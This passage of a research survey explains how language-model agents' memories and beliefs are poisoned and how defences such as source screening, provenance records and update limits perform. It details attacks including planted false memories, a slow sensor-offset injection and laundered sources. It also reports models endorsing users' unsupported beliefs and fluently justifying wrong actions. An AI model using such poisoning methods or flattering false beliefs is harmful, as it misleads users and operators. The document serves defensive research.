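Memory poisoning has also affected commercial products. Dash and colleagues cite incidents reported in 2025 and 2026 that involved Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on the manipulation of AI memory for profit, which the researchers called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A company that gets an assistant to remember its product as the best could benefit from every later recommendation, and the user would have little reason to suspect an attack. These citations don't show how common such attacks are or how often they succeed.

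### Defences for stored memory

The most drastic defence is to remove persistent memory. When Puppala, Hossain and colleagues removed it from two agents in *Agent-Fence*, failures caused by poisoned search results or manipulated plans fell by up to 35%. Many failures remained because false material can also do harm within a single session.

Operators who want to keep the memory can screen what goes into it, but a plausible falsehood gives a screen little to detect. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content filter rejected none of 360 false memories. Torres and colleagues propose a stricter policy that also considers the source. At its middle setting, a language model rates how trustworthy the origin of an entry is, $o$, and how much the entry resembles an instruction, $t$, both from 0 to 1. The policy rejects the entry if

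$$t\,(1-o) \ge 0.6$$

This stops instructions from strangers. But a contact detail has a $t$ of only 0.1, so the false address in the office example scores at most 0.1, whoever sent it. The policy also requires the entry to be useful, and a colleague's address would probably pass that test. The strictest setting adds checks for contradictions and unverifiable claims, and another screen examines memories when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that the system greatly reduces successful attacks and leaves the agent almost as useful.

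Source labels let an agent give less weight to a stranger's claim. A confident tone can make a false claim seem reliable, so a claim's trust score needs to depend on its source as well as its wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sets the trust score to the lower of the content score and the source score. A persuasive email with a content score of 0.9 and a source score of 0.2 gets 0.2. The same limit applies to any note the agent derives from the email, so summarizing the email can't raise the claim's score above 0.2.

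Deciding how much weight to give a label is hard. *Utility Under Attack* ranked memories by their relevance to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. One version worked no better than no defence. A stronger version subtracted 0.245 points from untrusted memories, while relevance could add at most 0.45, so a perfectly relevant untrusted memory ranked below a trusted one about half as relevant. In one test, this penalty excluded every memory needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. The paper suggests reserving some places for each kind of source instead, but doesn't test this.

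Labels also help only if the agent respects them. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) compared model-readable labels with rules that the surrounding software enforced. Labels alone were nearly sufficient for four commercially hosted models, but clearly insufficient for a fifth and for an open-weight model. But enforcement sometimes makes the agent ask the user to confirm a detail it already has right. If the memory software merges a trusted note with an untrusted one, the agent may also start to distrust what the user told it.

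Expiry dates limit how long a false memory can last, but they also delete true ones. An operator who discovers a malicious source could instead delete everything that came from it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* found that this works only if the agent's own notes still record where each fact came from.

An agent can also store what other people say as claims instead of facts. It would then record that an email gave a new address for the colleague, without replacing the address it already had. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), an agent with this kind of memory never asserted a planted falsehood in 42 trials. The trials used only 14 different questions, and even 42 independent trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The agent still has to decide which address to use. Before it sends anything confidential, it could check the company directory or call the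 colleague on a number it had before the email arrived.

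## Checking an agent's beliefs while they move

When a false belief builds up over several steps, an operator has time to notice it before it does much harm. The operator can watch for this by having a language model explain, at every step, what the agent believes and why it acted. This works only if the explanations look different when the belief is wrong.

### A fluent account of a false estimate

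Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested such explanations on a simulated agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent holds a probability distribution $q$ over the state $s$, which consists of the level of demand, its trend and its volatility. When a reading $o$ arrives, it chooses the $q$ that minimises a quantity called free energy:

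$$F = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(s) - \log p(o, s)]$$

This penalises a belief both for fitting the new reading badly and for moving far from the prediction. For a single quantity with normally distributed noise, the part of $F$ that depends on the new estimate $\mu$ is

$$\frac{(o - \mu)^2}{2R} + \frac{(\mu - \hat{x}^-)^2}{2P^-}$$

where $\hat{x}^-$ is the prediction, $P^-$ its variance and $R$ the variance of the sensor noise. The minimum is the Kalman filter's estimate. If the prediction is 52,000 megawatts (MW), the reading is 52,600 and the two variances are equal, the new estimate is 52,300.

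The researchers added 600 MW to every demand reading for ten consecutive hours. They chose this offset because the agent's normal error was about 403 MW, so the false readings would be only slightly outside its usual range. Although the offset was constant, each update moved the agent's estimate only partway toward the false reading, so the estimate rose gradually. By the tenth hour it was 490 MW higher than in a run with clean data. It recovered within three hours after the false readings stopped.

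GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each wrote a one-sentence explanation each hour. None of the 30 sentences mentioned a discrepancy, called the reading suspicious or recommended a check. Raval and colleagues call this failure belief-drift blindness. In the tenth hour, true demand was 52,180 MW and the false reading was 52,780 MW. GPT-4o called the agent's increase in generation "a routine response" to a short-term rise in demand.

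The prompt gave the models only the previous belief, the new reading, the updated belief, the next hour's forecast and the agent's action, with no earlier readings. In the tenth hour the updated belief was 52,640 MW, only 140 MW from the false reading, so the two seemed to agree well. The forecast of 52,300 MW was closer to the truth, but forecasts without the agent's corrections had an average error of 2,613 MW, so a gap of a few hundred megawatts was unremarkable. A human analyst with the same numbers would probably have missed the attack too. The prompt also told the models to focus on practical implications, "not the math".

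The only numerical diagnostic that showed the drift was the comparison with the clean run, which a real operator wouldn't have. The researchers didn't test the innovations or run a cumulative-sum detector, so it is unclear whether simple software would have done better. The paper's settings don't resolve this, because the agent's assumed sensor noise is ambiguous. The paper gives it as 2 MW, which would make a 600 MW jump 300 times the noise and easy to detect. But the prompt template multiplies the agent's numbers by 1,000 before displaying them, so the true setting may be 2,000 MW. In that case the jump is less than a third of the noise, and a test on single readings would almost never detect it.

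In another test, Raval and colleagues selected 20 cases per model in which the agent had changed generation in the wrong direction. Although the prompt contained useful evidence, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus justified the wrong action in 16 cases each, and Gemini in 19. Claude once attributed a cut in generation to "a softer next-hour load", although the forecast in its prompt was 370 MW above current demand. The prompt probably encouraged such answers by asking why the agent had chosen the action, not whether the action was sensible.

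All 30 sentences in the drift test describe one attack of one size, shown to three older models through one prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a fluent explanation can accompany a false belief, but not that language models generally cannot notice drift. It also provides no evidence about damage, because the agent's largest possible action was 5 MW on a grid of about 50,000 MW. Raval and colleagues suggest showing the explainer several recent steps, asking it whether the reading fits them, or giving it a demand estimate from another source, but they tested none of these. The demand estimate would be an independent check, and the only one of the three that could reveal a drift slow enough to look normal at every step.

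### Reminders during a conversation

An operator can also intervene in a conversation at intervals instead of waiting for an explanation to reveal a problem. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this idea in a pilot study, *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They wrote nine artificial user profiles designed to draw a model into endorsing unsupported beliefs. Each profile took part in three 12-turn conversations, for a total of 27. One of the three used periodic grounding, which repeatedly brings the model back to the evidence. Another began with a single instruction to adopt a safety-minded role, and the third had no intervention.

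Two language models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, scored how strongly each conversation confirmed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Conversations with periodic grounding scored an average of 0.55 points lower than those with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Of the $2^9 = 512$ ways to assign signs to the differences between the nine matched pairs, four give an average at least this far from zero, so the p-value is $4/512 \approx 0.008$. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such a small sample.

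The comparison with the single instruction matters more to an operator deciding whether to repeat the instruction. Periodic grounding scored only 0.03 points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.20 points lower to 0.18 points higher, so any advantage of repetition was probably small over 12 turns. The pilot didn't test much longer conversations, in which the model might stop following an instruction given at the start.

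The judges couldn't see the interventions, but the model's replies gave some clues. A simple classifier identified the right policy from the replies in 15 of the 27 conversations, while guessing would get about nine right. The judges may therefore have rewarded a cautious style as well as better judgement. The conversations also involved no human users, and nobody deliberately planted a falsehood.

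*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language increased over long conversations with a chatbot, but the increase shrank or reversed when the researchers gave the model a score of that language at every turn. Unlike a fixed reminder, the score changes with the conversation, so the model can use it to detect drift.

### Recording each change of belief

Li and colleagues, whose "Cognitive Firewall" limits weakly supported updates, propose that agents record every important change of belief, along with the evidence for it, where that evidence came from, and whether the sources are independent. The software would use these records to check each change before the agent could store it, act on it or pass it to another agent.

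A language model first reads a message and turns it into a proposed change to the agent's beliefs, with links to the supporting passages. Ordinary software then checks the sender, date, signature and history of each source, and traces the sources back to their origins. If several sources have the same origin, it treats their evidence as linked. It then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it. It holds any change that could have serious effects and has missing or conflicting source information.

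A formula limits how far one update can move the strength of a belief:

$$B = \eta\,Q\,(1-u)(1-r)$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the evidence, including its independence, $u$ is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, and $r$ measures signs of pressure, such as urgency or unsupported repetition. All three range from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ sets the overall scale. Uncertainty makes a Kalman filter update more, so the driverless-car attackers waited until the filter was uncertain. In this formula, uncertainty makes the agent update less, which removes that weakness but also slows learning about subjects the agent knows little about.

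### Three reports from one origin

Suppose a purchasing agent has to judge whether a large copper smelter has closed. It puts the probability at 50% and will order extra copper if that rises above 80%. A trade newsletter, a news site and another company's agent then report the closure. All three got the story from one anonymous forum post by someone who wants to sell copper.

How much the reports are worth depends on how closely their errors are linked. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates this effect exactly for a simple model in which each report is right 65% of the time. The table applies the paper's results to the smelter. Dependence is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is.

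| Dependence between the reports | Worth of the three, in independent reports | Probability that the smelter has closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

An agent that treats the three articles as independent raises its estimate from 50% to 86% and places the order. If the software traces the articles to the same anonymous forum post, it counts them as one report, and the estimate rises only to 65%, so the agent doesn't order. The software then records the change from 50% to 65%, the three articles that supported it, and their shared source.

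The limit on each update gives some protection even if the language model proposes 86%. With $\eta = 1$, $Q = 0.5$, $u = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, the largest permitted change is 0.2, so the software stops the estimate at 70%. But this limit doesn't stop a series of small updates, so the estimate could rise again if a fourth article repeats the story a week later. Li and colleagues therefore also compare the total change with all the evidence collected so far. The fourth article has the same origin as the others, so it adds no new evidence.

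To learn more, the agent needs evidence with a different origin, such as shipping records from the smelter's port.

Li and colleagues tested the two checks, on shared origins and on accumulated change, in four-round attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o mini. Without a defence, the agent accepted 74 of 240 unsafe updates. A list of trusted sources reduced this to 24, and a classifier trained on source information reduced it to 20. The classifier missed only cases where a trusted source gradually changed its claims. The full system accepted no unsafe updates and blocked none of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent tried to make. When the researchers removed both checks, the agent again accepted 74 unsafe updates.

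The attacks were the kinds of manipulation the checks were designed to find, and the system had accurate information about each claim's source. The result shows that the checks work under those conditions, which an adversary would try to change.

### Whether a language model notices a shared origin

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice a shared origin without extra software, using invented facts and short collections of web pages. In one test, every page had the same neutral style and only the citations differed, leading back either to one origin or to two independent ones. The table shows how often six of the twelve models presented the claim as established.

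| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers substantially because of the citations. Sonnet and Haiku did well in an earlier test, where the original page was openly a guess, but they seem to have reacted to the page's wording rather than to the shared origin.

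Models sometimes recognized that a claim was weakly sourced but still presented it as established. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of 100 weakly sourced claims. When it then answered from its own summary of the pages, it presented 76 of the 100 as established. Attaching its verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced this to three. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, still got 22 of 30 cases wrong when it had a full map of the citations, but none when it had the verdict. These results support keeping an explicit record, but relying on that record makes it a single point of failure. When the sources were wrongly labeled as independent, models presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases.

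Repeating a claim can persuade a model even when the claim isn't attributed to anyone. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), Hu and Qu showed six small open-weight models a wrong answer repeated six times with no source. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check their work.

### Sources that only look independent

Tracing works best when sources cite each other openly. *LaunderBench* always showed the citations, but an adversary who writes three articles can omit them, change the wording and publish under three names. The software must then infer a shared origin from similar text or publication dates, and either can mislead it. Honest publishers also make one source look like several by accident. The ICML website lists the 27-conversation pilot a second time, as *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety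 Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, with the same authors and abstract, so an agent that counted titles would mistake it for two studies that agree.

Li and colleagues have not yet tested their system against forged source information or a corrupted list of sources. An adversary could also alter the record after it is written. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in language-model agents, found no system shown to make tampering evident.

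The attack with true social media posts showed that independent sources don't protect an agent from its own false inferences. In a follow-up paper, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), Hu, He and colleagues recommend also recording which connections the agent added itself.

Even a perfect record can't show that a trusted source is giving false information. In the electricity experiment, the record would have shown ten upward changes, all based on one demand sensor. At most, that might have prompted an operator to look for another measurement.

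### The price of caution

Stricter checks also block honest updates. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off using a set of deceptive requests involving images. Without a defence, 68% of the model's replies to these requests were unsafe. The researchers adjusted the threshold on one set of harmless cases and tested it on another. A setting that blocked 3% of the harmless cases reduced unsafe replies to 6.7%, but reducing them to 1.8% required blocking almost 19% of the harmless cases. The records also create a privacy risk, since they could reveal which kinds of pressure a particular user gives in to.

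Counting every source only once can itself be a mistake, because reports from the same source can have independent errors. Three reporters who separately question the same smelter manager may each notice something the others missed. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source only once when reports carried the same source label but had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had given almost exactly the right probabilities without this instruction, but with it their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction helped GPT-6 Luna, which had weighed the reports badly without it. A developer therefore has to test such a rule on the particular model that will use it.

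The opposite danger is an agent that keeps a belief after the world has changed. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe an agent in a simulated household that sees a knife on a table and then keeps searching for one. They had agents predict the result of each action, compare the prediction with what they observed and then update a written belief. This raised success rates on three benchmarks, with gains ranging from less than one percentage point to more than 30. A firewall that held back surprising observations for verification could make this error worse, because the agent would continue to act on its old belief while a true report was being checked.

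*Belief Engine* (2026) describes a system that lets developers adjust how readily an agent changes its beliefs. The system also logs the arguments behind each change and their weights. Tests of this setting, like tests of resistance to persuasion, have to include genuine corrections as well as misleading input.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks models' beliefs as they change, using logic puzzles in which software can calculate the correct belief after every turn. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed when it had to work out a hidden rule from examples. A case counted as a failure if the model got it wrong in any of three attempts.

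| Failure | No help | Instructions for tracking beliefs | Trained on these puzzles | Trained on circuit puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief when nothing relevant had changed | 47% | 49% | 6% | 31% |
| Wrong belief after a correction | 60% | 69% | 8% | 34% |
| Misled by irrelevant text | 84% | 81% | 19% | 42% |

The instructions barely helped, and they made the model respond worse to corrections. Training reduced all three kinds of failure, even when it used a different type of puzzle, which suggests that a model can become more stable without becoming more resistant to correction. But every correction in these puzzles was genuine and clearly labelled, so the model never had to judge whether a correction was false.
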